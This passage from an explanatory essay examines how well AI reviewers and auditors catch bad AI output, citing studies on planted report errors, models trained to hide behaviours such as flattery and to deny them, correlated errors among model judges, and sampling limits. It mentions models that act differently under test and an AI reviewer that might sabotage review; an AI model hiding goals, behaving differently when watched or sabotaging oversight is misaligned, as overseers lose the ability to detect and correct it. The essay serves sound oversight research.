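This formula is sensible for deciding which comments to show, but it doesn't account for what happens when the reviewer shows none and the developer therefore checks less carefully. The AI reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself, leaving 64 percent with a clean review. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer changes now need a later bug fix, which is encouraging, but they give no figure or comparison group.

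### Planted flaws

In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested how well people could find errors in a research paper about an AI agent's work. They altered the paper so that some claims misrepresented the agent's results, then gave eight reviewers an hour each to check it. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's full records and an AI auditor that could search them.

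Reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each. The four without it found one in total, an average of 0.25 each. The difference is very large, but the groups were tiny, and one group had records that the other never saw, so the auditor may not account for all of it. The experiment also couldn't have detected much complacency, because the unaided reviewers found almost nothing.

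The researchers tested AI auditors without people as well. They took 50 claims from an agent's report, falsified 25, and asked the auditor to find the false ones. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best auditor scored 0.965 with the agent's well-organised records, but only 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that called every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without the records the best auditor must have missed most of the false claims.

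Auditors did worse on records from two other research agents. In one case, the researchers had deleted a report's warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors given this case missed the deletion. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and the report contained no false number to check against it.

*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes a study in which 18 graduate students in software engineering made 1,080 judgements about whether an update to an AI agent had preserved a particular behaviour. They saw the code change alone, with three raw transcripts, or with a set of behavioural tests and their results. The tests reduced both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. But the researchers told the students which behaviour to consider each time, so nobody had to notice a change that no test covered.

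Finding an unknown flaw is harder. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only talk to the model, and in 58 percent when it also had the best additional tool. A newer investigator would probably do better, since this one ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

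One tool made the investigator slightly worse overall. It supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations that an automated system had already held with the model. With the summaries, the investigator detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The summaries came from a fairly narrow range of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. A patent examiner who starts from a tool's list similarly risks missing what the list leaves out. More generally, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator.

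### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Unlike a patent search tool, which has no connection with the inventor, an AI reviewer may share training data, or even an underlying model, with the system it reviews. OpenAI used the same model to write code and to review it. If that model doesn't recognise that a certain way of handling passwords is unsafe, it may write code with that flaw and then approve it.

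Using a model from another company as the checker helps less than one might hope. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 130 language models, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their errors were unrelated. After this adjustment, the more accurate models still made more similar mistakes, including when different developers had built them. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

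These results come from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues did not establish what causes the correlations they found. But Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer tests. Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while a model's errors correlated with those of unaided people at 0.41.

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of bad transcripts and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

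both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of what they should find. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same 1 percent. With an error correlation of 0.60, both would miss 6.4 percent, so the second model would catch only about a third of what the first missed. An equally accurate person working unaided, whose errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the first model's, would catch about half. These correlations come from harder tasks with error rates above a third, so the exact numbers may not apply here. The person's advantage also depends on working unaided, since people with AI help corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

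### Systems that behave differently under test

An AI system can behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a patent's text is the same for every reader. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which means dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Whether a reviewer has found every bad transcript and whether the transcripts show how the system behaves with customers are separate questions, though a document search combines them. A reviewer might catch every bad transcript in a company's test results and still learn little about how the system behaves with customers, because the bad behaviour never occurred in the tests.

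Transcripts from real use are therefore better material for finding bad behaviour and for measuring reviewers. A company can take bad transcripts that customers reported, remove the model's flags, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. This method measures the reviewers fairly because the system can't change a transcript that already exists, but it can't measure their recall for behaviour that no customer has noticed.

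### Labels that came from the tool

Nobody has a complete list of the bad transcripts in a real collection, and the partial lists often depend on the tool they are meant to test. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test set contained only issues people had already identified. They measured their AI reviewer's recall on comments that an earlier version had made and people had confirmed, so a bug that both versions overlooked could not count as a miss. Even on this favourable set, recall was lower for code written by the model than for code written by people.

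*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gives a more extreme example. One author checked automatic labels on 90 transcripts of AI agents. The reviewer could see the labels while checking and, for 67 of the transcripts, confirmed all the labels in one step. The reviewer and the software agreed on whether the agent's final answer was correct in 67 out of 67 cases, all of them one-step confirmations. The paper acknowledges that this method favours agreement, but a reader who saw only the 100 percent figure might have taken it for the result of an independent check.

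### No bad case in 3,000 transcripts

Reading a random sample of the transcripts the model didn't flag avoids this dependence, but it has the same problem as elusion sampling in a patent collection. Suppose the second model flags 5,000 of the ten million transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 400 of those are bad. The company then reads 3,000 random transcripts from the rest and finds nothing wrong.

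If one unflagged transcript in 1,000 were bad, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the sample is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.1 percent, or about 10,000 bad transcripts in ten million. The model's recall could be anywhere from about 4 percent (400 out of roughly 10,400) to 100 percent.

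If reviewers recognise only half of the bad transcripts, up to about 20,000 could remain even when they find none in a random sample of 3,000. To show that no more than 100 remain, the company would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts without finding a bad one, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A sample of 3,000 is still worth reading because it can reveal a common problem that the model doesn't flag.

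### When relying on the AI would be right

AI reviewers may soon be so much better than unaided people that relying on them is correct. The evidence for this is strong, and much of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini beat the majority vote of lay people by 19 points. The four people who audited the research paper without AI found one inserted error in total. If an AI reviewer finds 99 percent of bad transcripts and a person would find a tenth of those it misses, the person adds 0.1 points of recall and would probably be more useful doing other work.

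On one set of deception tests, people and GPT-5-mini were about equally accurate overall, but people more often noticed manipulation and the model more often noticed technical threats. The model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so nobody could have used it to decide which cases needed a person.

Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. Human values change, and an AI can't settle what people want in a new situation without asking them. A capable AI reviewer might also sabotage the review, so its past accuracy would be a poor guide to its reliability. The second reason supports independent checks more than having a person approve whatever the AI reviewer concludes.

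Being more accurate than an unaided person is therefore not enough to justify full reliance on the AI reviewer. To test whether reliance is justified, the company would need a few hundred bad cases found without the AI, for instance through customer complaints and unaided reading. It would mix these with ordinary cases and give the same set to the AI alone, to people alone and to people with the AI. Reliance would be reasonable if the AI missed very few bad cases and unaided people caught hardly any of the ones it missed. If unaided people caught many of the cases the AI missed and people with the AI did not, using the AI would be suppressing corrections that the company needs.

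If the AI caught all of 300 such cases, its miss rate on cases like them would be at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The company would need a separate set for each kind of behaviour, because results on flattery don't show how well the AI catches deleted tests. It would also have to repeat the measurement when either model changed. The acceptable miss rate depends on the harm a miss would cause. The company might accept missing 1 percent of 10,000 deleted tests, which would leave 100 customers with broken software, but it could hardly accept the same rate for attempts to sabotage a power station.
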